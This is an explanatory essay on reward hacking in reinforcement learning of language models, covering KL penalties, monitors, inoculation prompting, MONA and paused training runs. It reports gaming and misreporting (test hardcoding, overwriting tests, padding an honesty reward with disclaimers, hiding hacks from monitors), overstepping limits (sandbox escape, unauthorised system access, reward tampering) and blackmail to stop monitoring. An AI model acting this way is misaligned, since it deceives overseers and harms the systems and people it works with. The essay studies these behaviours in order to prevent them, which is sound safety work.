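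The same model can also pursue reward in some settings and not in others. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat, then reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. A developer therefore needs to test for reward-seeking in the settings where the model will work. The developer also needs to repeat the test during training, since the early copy of o3 gave little sign of how the late one would behave.

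## Testing whether a penalty for leaving the base model contains the search

Developers can try to combine the safety of imitation with the gains of search by adding the KL penalty mentioned earlier, which penalises the model for moving away from a reference model (usually a copy saved just before reinforcement learning began). They hope that if the reference model almost never produces some behaviour, the penalty for making it common will exceed the reward for it.

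### The objective and its solution

Write p₀(y) for the reference model's probability of an output y, p(y) for the trained model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training with the penalty tries to maximise

average r(y) − β · KL(p‖p₀),

where β sets the price of moving away. KL(p‖p₀) is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained model's own outputs, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in where the reward comes from. Practical algorithms only approximate it.

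The best policy is

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals p*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses this equivalence to treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

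With a pass/fail reward, the factor for accepted outputs is exp(1/β). The table applies this to the earlier example of a hack that starts at 0.1%.

| β | Honest success, easy prompt | Honest success, hard prompt | Hack, hard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 8.7% | 87% |

Changing the penalty's strength, β, does not change the 10-to-1 odds of a hack over an honest solution on the hard prompt, so a strong penalty keeps hacks rare there only by also holding back honest progress.

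GRPO weakens the penalty on hard prompts because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. If q is the share of outputs accepted, the reward gap between an accepted and a rejected output becomes 1/√(q(1 − q)) instead of 1. On the hard prompt q is 0.11%, so the gap is about 30, and a β of 0.5 initially has the effect of a β of about 0.017. These figures follow from the idealised analysis in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which uses the exact pass rate. In a real group of 16 with one accepted output, the gap would be about 4.

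### What a budget in nats can buy

Developers can also cap the KL divergence from the base model instead of penalizing it. If the base model produces an output with probability p₀, a model trained to produce that output every time has a KL divergence of ln(1/p₀) nats. This is 6.9 nats for a base probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million, so doubling the cap from 6.9 to 13.8 nats lets the trained model always produce an exploit that is a thousand times rarer in the base model.

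Making an exploit common takes less KL divergence from the base model than making it certain. Raising a one-in-a-million exploit to 10% of outputs takes about 1.1 nats, and raising it to 1% takes about 0.08. On the hard prompt, making the hack certain takes 6.9 nats and making honest success certain takes 9.2, so a limit high enough to allow the honest solution also allows the hack.

A per-token limit on divergence from the base model can look much tighter than it is. The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so an average of 0.02 nats per token allows 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. That is enough to make an output certain even if its probability under the base model was about one in 485 million. The model can concentrate nearly all of this divergence in the few tokens that start an exploit.

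The penalty is more useful against text that is unlikely throughout under the reference model. A string of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand given those before it, adds about 690 nats to the penalty. A short, ordinary-looking command that exits a test early might add only a few.

### Choosing the best of many samples

Best-of-n selection is a simpler search that draws n outputs from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, without training the model. Researchers commonly give its KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

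*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which earlier work had claimed was exact, is an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two equally likely outputs, even choosing the best of a million samples gives a KL divergence from the base model of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is close to the true value when each output is so rare that the n samples are unlikely to include repeats.

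Policies with the same KL divergence from the base model can hack at very different rates. Best-of-1,000 sampling can't make any output more than 1,000 times as likely, so it produces a one-in-a-million exploit at most 0.1% of the time. A trained policy with the same divergence, about 5.9 nats, could produce that exploit about 48% of the time. KL divergence is an average, so it allows a huge increase in the probability of one rare output if the rest of the distribution changes little.

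### A base model that imitates someone trustworthy

The penalty for bad behaviour depends on how much probability the reference model gives it. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that this probability may not be low enough for the penalty to prevent it, even if the model learned only from trustworthy people. Cohen and Hutter have also argued that imitation is probably safe on its own, but here the imitator is the reference for a search.

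The argument starts from a trusted policy, such as the behaviour of people who would never do certain bad things. The base policy predicts the trusted policy's actions by Bayesian inference over every computer program that could generate behaviour. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, which then rises or falls according to how well the program predicts what the trusted people did.

Accurate imitation makes KL(trusted‖base) small, while the penalty limits KL(new‖base). Neither limits KL(new‖trusted). Suppose the trusted people never delete a log file in some situation, but the base policy does so one time in a thousand. KL(trusted‖base) is then only about 0.001 nats. A new policy identical to the base incurs no penalty, but KL(new‖trusted) is infinite.

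The base policy gives bad behaviour some probability because it has no data on situations that have never come up. For example, the program "act like the trusted people until event E, then get as much reward as possible" makes exactly the same predictions as "act like the trusted people" until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can lower its weight relative to the simpler program. It is penalised only for its extra length.

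Write K(·) for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies something, U for the function that adds up rewards, h for the history so far, and v for any expected reward below the maximum. When E happens for the first time, there is a policy π that expects more than v and satisfies

KL(π‖base) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v · base(h)) + d bits.

The constant d covers the code for searching through policies, and the third term covers the description of what the search looks for. The published theorem has a looser bound, but its proof supports this one. If the total were 100 bits, the penalty for π would be at most about 69 nats, whether it ran for a thousand steps or a billion.

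More training data helps very little. It includes some simple events that were previously unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy could imitate the base model without penalty until such an event occurs, then diverge from it as far as the limit on the total penalty allows.

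Changing the distance measure doesn't easily fix this either. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under a limit on this distance, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the base policy is the trusted policy itself. A limit on KL, unlike one on total variation distance, at least rules out actions that the base policy never takes.

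### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The team also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The trained agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply.

The team struggled to find a workable size for an ordinary per-token penalty, because a small one stopped mattering once the agent found a good strategy and a large one kept it from learning anything. They therefore built a hard limit into the agent, which allowed it to diverge from the base model by a total of 10 or 20 nats in each 256-token conversation.

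The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty line tended to lead to an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. At 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, which makes sense because a model that predicts text will continue a pattern of silence once the transcript contains one.

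When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget left empty lines about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20.

If making an event certain takes 10 nats, its base probability is about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even this share of real teaching conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. They didn't measure the true rate, so their view that the base model overestimates this behaviour is a plausible guess. The experiment clearly shows that a small budget can allow a lasting change, but it didn't test their claim about unprecedented events. It also covered only seven training runs, and the team discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

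### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. If three models put the chance of deleting a log file at 2%, 1% and zero, the pessimistic imitator puts it at zero. These minimum probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

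If the set includes the true model of the trusted policy, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted policy does. Any policy within a given budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the trusted policy. By keeping more models, developers can raise the probability that the set includes the true one as high as they want, but more models also disagree more, which leads to more requests for help.

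Cohen, Hutter and Nanda showed earlier that the probability of asking tends to fall over time, since the sum of its cubes stays finite. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model. The team suggests that a collection of models might be a step towards one, but hesitates to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. Staying close to human behaviour could also prevent some useful superhuman behaviour.

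### How far the argument applies to real models

Real base models aren't ideal Bayesian predictors, and it is unclear how much probability they give to programs like "imitate until E, then maximise reward". Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they favour short programs, which, if true, would make the theory more relevant. Their experiment fits the broader idea that simple behaviour incurs little penalty, but the behaviour they observed was silence, which is much simpler than a plan to take control of a reward system.

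The theorem also shows that the penalty permits a policy, but not that training can find it. An output that requires 69 nats of divergence from the base model to make certain has a base probability of about one in 10³⁰, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would almost certainly not contain it unless training raised its probability gradually. If an exploit has to appear all at once, sampling becomes a tighter limit than the penalty at around 15 nats. The theorem is therefore a stronger warning about future systems that can plan their way to an exploit than about current training.

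Ordinary hacks pose a simpler problem, because the reference model may already have learned them from its training text. If it had copied the 1.2% hack rate from o4-mini's number-puzzle solutions, a policy could hack every time with a KL divergence of only 4.4 nats from the reference model. A pessimistic imitator wouldn't rule these hacks out either, because its demonstrators produce them.

### Rewards with extreme errors

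The penalty can also fail if the reward is occasionally far too high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true quality and an error. It examines the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Suppose the chance that an output from the base model has a reward error above t is 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a divergence from the base model of about 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million in 0.001% of outputs adds at least 10 as well, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can reach any average reward with a divergence close to zero, while average quality barely changes. If the tail falls exponentially, extreme outputs are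 so rare that going further into the tail doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given reward.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring strings. One string it found was so improbable under the base model that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence from that model, and this would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it couldn't rule out worse ones.

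They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can raise quality without limit. Errors probably aren't independent in practice, which may be why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality fall under strong optimisation. But when Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues simulated small artificial environments in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), true reward eventually dropped as optimisation of a proxy grew stronger in only 19.3% of experiments. A penalty that stops the search before such a drop would help, but setting it requires knowing roughly where the drop begins.

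A pass/fail verifier avoids catastrophic Goodhart because its reward can't exceed 1, though it can still accept ordinary hacks. Unbounded scores are more vulnerable to it. If a task rewards a model according to how many times faster a program runs, tampering with the timer could produce an enormous score.

### Training with and without the penalty

Evidence from language models suggests that a penalty can slow hacking without preventing it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* cites Lambert and colleagues, who saw hacking when they trained on verifiable constraints, such as formatting rules, with a weak penalty.

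*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026) gives a more direct comparison. It is an open replication of the 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to hack led to wider misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute on difficult programming problems. The environment had three known loopholes, one of which was to exit with a success code before the tests ran. The prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them.

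The team set β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02, and also tried 0.1 in separate runs with one 32-billion-parameter model. All four models learned to hack at most settings, generally sooner when β was lower. Misbehaviour on unrelated tests was less consistent than in the original study. In some runs, the model's written reasoning was a less faithful account of its hacking when the penalty was on, but Golechha and colleagues don't claim that the penalty caused this, because they compared only a few runs.

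The continued hacking is unsurprising given the formula. Without any rescaling of rewards, an extra reward of 1 can offset the penalty for a divergence of up to 1/β nats, which is 50 nats at β = 0.02. A hack that the prompt describes probably requires far less divergence than that. The replication therefore provides little evidence about whether a penalty can stop a hack that the model rarely produces. At β = 0.1, the reward and penalty balance at a starting rate of about one in 22,000, so a better test would plant hacks with starting rates above and below that and repeat each run several times.

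## Choosing measures that reduce the pressure

A hack spreads through a training run if the model samples it, the verifier accepts it, and the update strengthens it. Developers can limit the update with a KL penalty. They can also change what the model samples, what the verifier accepts, and how the update treats outputs that look like hacks.

### Using less reinforcement learning

The most drastic measure is to stop using reinforcement learning to make models more capable. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* proposes that developers stick to models trained to predict text, with RLHF to make them helpful, and gain further ability by building software around them. The software might let the model reason in writing, search the web or call itself many times. According to the post, this is safer because a simple model makes each small step, and people can read the text that connects the steps.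 Reinforcement learning on final answers rewards any reasoning that leads to the right answer, so the text may stop showing how the model reached it.

A commenter drew the opposite conclusion. For a given level of ability, they preferred a weaker text predictor with reinforcement learning on its written reasoning, because more of the work would then happen in readable text. The post's author replied that developers shouldn't treat the level of ability as given, since their first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether developers would accept weaker models, and another commenter put the chance at about zero.

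R1-Zero's score on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning, which gives a rough idea of how much ability a developer might give up by not using it. Software built around a text predictor could recover some of that ability, but picking the best of several outputs would bring back a mild form of search.

One possible compromise, included in *A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, is to distill a model trained with reinforcement learning into a second model. The developer has to filter the first model's outputs with a better check than the original verifier, because the number puzzle's own test passed all of o4-mini's successful hacks. A slow, careful check may be practical for 16,000 examples but not for millions of rollouts.

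### Repairing environments and verifiers

Repair changes what the verifier accepts or what the model can reach. It doesn't have to reduce the model's ability. For example, hardening the environment in Thaman's benchmark removed most exploits with almost no drop in task success. Repair also includes removing tasks that no honest attempt can pass, since only hacks earn reward on those.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real, unrepaired environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several released Claude models behaved better in the cybersecurity simulations. This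 is good evidence that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour. But training on 80 flawed environments exposes a model to them far more heavily than including a few in an ordinary training mixture, so the experiment doesn't show how much fixing one environment helps.

Developers may not be able to repair flawed environments as fast as new ones are added. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than they could be fixed. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt their underlying software, flagged more than 10% of the environments in the mixture, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Some flaws still got through, in part because human reviewers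 had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Deng and colleagues cite this episode as a sign that repair can remain a bottleneck even after a developer has detected the hacks. They also expect repair to become harder as training environments grow more complex and more like real workplaces. Even if reviewers miss only a small share of the flaws, several can remain in training. If 10% of 1,000 environments are flawed and reviewers catch 90% of those, ten flawed environments remain.

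The SimHack simulator could help a developer decide what to repair first, because it estimates how strongly a rewarded hack on one prompt spreads to others. In the runs where prompts showed example tests, the top-ranked prompt asked for a function that counts ways to colour a grid. The sampled hack returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size. Such hardcoding was much rarer at first than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it came to dominate training. A developer who repaired only the most frequent failures could therefore miss the ones most likely to spread.

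### Penalizing or discarding detected hacks

If a loophole remains, a monitor can look for outputs that use it. The developer can then subtract a penalty from the reward of each flagged output or screen it out of the update. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares these two measures with inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to use the loophole during training.

The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps with no countermeasure, 79% of its answers were hacks, and another 14% were correct but also overwrote the tests. Each setting had three training runs.

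With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. Models trained with either measure solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Screening was slightly less effective because correct answers that overwrote the tests weren't flagged and still earned reward, so overwriting became more common.

Real monitors make mistakes, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a passing output earns 1, the monitor catches a share c of hacks, and each flagged output loses P. A hack then earns on average

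1 − cP.

The penalty in these experiments equalled the reward for a correct answer, so P was 1. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack still earns 0.1 on average. That is more than an honest attempt earns on a problem with a 5% success rate, so training can still favour the hack. Raising P to 2 lowers the hack's average reward to −0.8, but a correct solution that the monitor wrongly flags then scores −1, less than a program that fails.

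Screening removes hacks from the update without penalizing them, and any hack it misses earns full reward. At a starting rate of 0.09% and 256 outputs per step, 200 steps would contain about 46 attempted hacks. A screen that catches 90% would miss about five, and each of those could make further hacks more likely. Screening out too many honest answers makes this worse, because the missed hacks then make up a larger share of the batch.

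The results mostly fit this account. *Steering RL Training* tested three imperfect monitors:

- A perfect monitor with 10% of its labels flipped at random. Under the penalty, one run of three learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It was right about 80% of the time in the penalty runs, yet none of them learned to hack. One of the three screening runs did.
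- Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge. It was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks. It gave some protection as a penalty, while two of its three screening runs learned to hack.

Overall accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of whether hacking would emerge. It was a better predictor of coding performance, which was worse with less accurate monitors under both measures. At equal accuracy, screening reduced performance slightly less than the penalty did, by about 2.3%. Across the imperfect monitors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. With three runs per setting, this is enough evidence to support a general preference for penalties, but not to rank individual monitors.

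Training against a monitor can also teach a model to conceal its hacks, even if the monitor is highly accurate. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues raise this risk in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Still, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that better-designed monitors cut hacking from 70–100% to 0% in two other settings, one where a medical chatbot could earn reward through flattery and one where a model could invent facts in biographies.

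### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the loophole open and changes the training prompt. The developer adds text saying that exploiting the tests is acceptable or even the goal, then removes it before using the model. In the working-days task, the text might say that passing the five tests is all that matters. A model rewarded for hardcoding under this prompt can learn to hardcode when asked. Without that text, the same reward may teach the model to cheat against the user's wishes, which is more likely to carry over to other kinds of misbehaviour.

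The method could limit both hacking after the developer removes the prompt and misbehaviour on unrelated tasks. Results on hacking vary. Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the number-puzzle prompts during training, and two Qwen models hacked nearly every time. When the researchers removed the sentence for testing, hacking almost disappeared. In *Steering RL Training*, protection was incomplete and varied greatly between runs, and some models kept hacking almost as much as before. The prompt that protected best described the loophole explicitly and damaged coding performance the most.

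MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to hack led to wider misbehaviour, but that inoculation prompting could prevent this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested inoculation prompting independently with Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, using it in five of ten runs. They scored each model on a combined measure that included its willingness to frame a colleague and to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Models that hacked without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Inoculated models also learned to hack, but their scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.

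By contrast, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Whether the method works seems to depend on the model, the environment and the wording, so developers have to test it in the training run where they plan to use it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning, so that the developer wouldn't have to control every later prompt. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix bugs. The model came to approve of hacking and defended that view in debates. But after reinforcement learning, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, which was worse than without inoculation. It also learned to hack faster, within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run.

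A second set of documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, and models that learned to hack did adopt those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A model's stated approval of hacking therefore does not reliably predict what it will learn from hacking.

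*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* suggests nearly the reverse of inoculation. The developer tells the model not to hack while sampling, then removes that instruction when calculating the update. If the instruction cuts the hack rate from 1% to 0.01%, exposure to hacking falls by a factor of 100, and the update still strengthens honest work under an ordinary prompt. The list doesn't report an experiment. The update would probably be less accurate, because the outputs come from a different prompt than the one the model trains on.

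### Rewarding approved steps instead of outcomes

Outcome-based training credits every step in a successful rollout. Process-based training instead scores each step by whether an overseer approves of it, without waiting for the outcome.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is a version of this idea. The overseer may think far ahead when judging a step, but the update gives the step no credit for rewards that arrive later. In the two-step exploit described earlier, training would make opening the test file more common only if the overseer approved of it, because the later success of the cheat wouldn't reinforce that step.

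This protection mainly covers hacks that take several steps, and the quick list suggests MONA for those. If one edit contains the whole lookup table, the protection depends on whether the overseer recognises it. The overseer's approval is also a proxy, and a model could learn to write persuasive justifications for bad steps. The pressure then shifts from the test suite to the overseer, which is an improvement only if the overseer is harder to fool.

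The drawbacks could be large. An overseer who doesn't see why an unusual step is good won't reward it, so the model may never learn strategies like AlphaGo's move 37. Judging each step also takes far more work than running one test at the end. A run with 5.3 million rollouts of 50 steps each would need about 266 million judgments, more than people could supply. An AI judge could supply them, but it would make systematic errors of its own.

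### Stopping a run and going back

A developer can also stop training and return to a saved copy of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned one, and it was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic restarted from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the environments responsible. Three days of training is a small loss, but the method depends on noticing the problem early, and Anthropic didn't detect Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to hack until late in training.

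Anthropic paused training again after it found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It halted higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. By August 31 most of the training had resumed, but some environments still awaited manual review or an updated classifier. Pausing training didn't address the immediate cause of the incidents, a misconfiguration that left internet access open during the evaluations. Anthropic suspects, but hasn't shown, that flawed training environments contributed.

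In a later assessment, Anthropic simulated one such evaluation and found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding training environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. This may explain part of the improvement, but the models differ in other ways too. Before acting, the models also correctly wrote that their surroundings were simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

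The same assessment found that monitors reading a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it runs, caught these behaviours reliably.

A pause helps only if developers use it to repair the training environments. Otherwise, the same environments will reinforce the same hacks when training resumes. A company that pauses alone also falls behind its competitors. Anthropic says it would welcome a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate the pace of development.

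### Applying the measures to hardcoded tests

Repair is the best first measure for the working-days task. A developer can write one correct reference function and use it to generate tests with new pairs of dates for every rollout, where the model can't access them. A lookup table for five pairs would then fail. A complete table would need about 133,000 entries even for dates within a single year, so writing the calendar arithmetic would be much easier.

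Many real tasks have no reference function, so the developer needs a monitor. It could flag code that compares its input with particular dates and returns a fixed number. But a legitimate function may also contain a list of dates, because working days depend on public holidays. If the monitor flags those lists, penalizing the flagged code will teach the model to ignore holidays. The developer should therefore test the monitor on legitimate solutions that contain such lists before letting it affect the reward.

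The size of the penalty matters most on hard prompts. If honest attempts succeed 0.01% of the time and the monitor catches 90% of lookup tables, a lookup table still earns an average reward of 0.1 with a penalty of 1, about 1,000 times an honest attempt's average. A penalty above about 1.11 makes the lookup table's average negative. The developer could also mix in easier versions, such as dates within one week, since the monitoring study found that easier problems can reduce hacking. Putting all the easier versions at the start is riskier, given SimHack's results on prompt order.

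Inoculation is more useful as a backup for loopholes the developer hasn't found. The training prompt would say that only the tests matter. The developer would later remove that sentence and count how often the model writes lookup tables on new tasks with weak tests. The check should include requests such as "just make the tests pass", because a user who writes something close to the training prompt might bring the hardcoding back.

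Step-by-step approval adds little here because the whole table can appear in one edit, which a monitor can read just as well. It makes more sense for a long repository task, where opening a test file, changing a setting and editing a build script might each look harmless.

The developer should also ask whether this task needs reinforcement learning. Programmers have written many functions that count working days, and a model trained on reviewed examples could probably learn to write one without being trained against the five tests. The developer could then keep reinforcement learning for tasks where imitation falls short and it has a reliable verifier. In those runs, the developer should save copies of the model often and check some accepted programs against fresh tests, so that it still has a clean copy to return to when the first lookup table appears.
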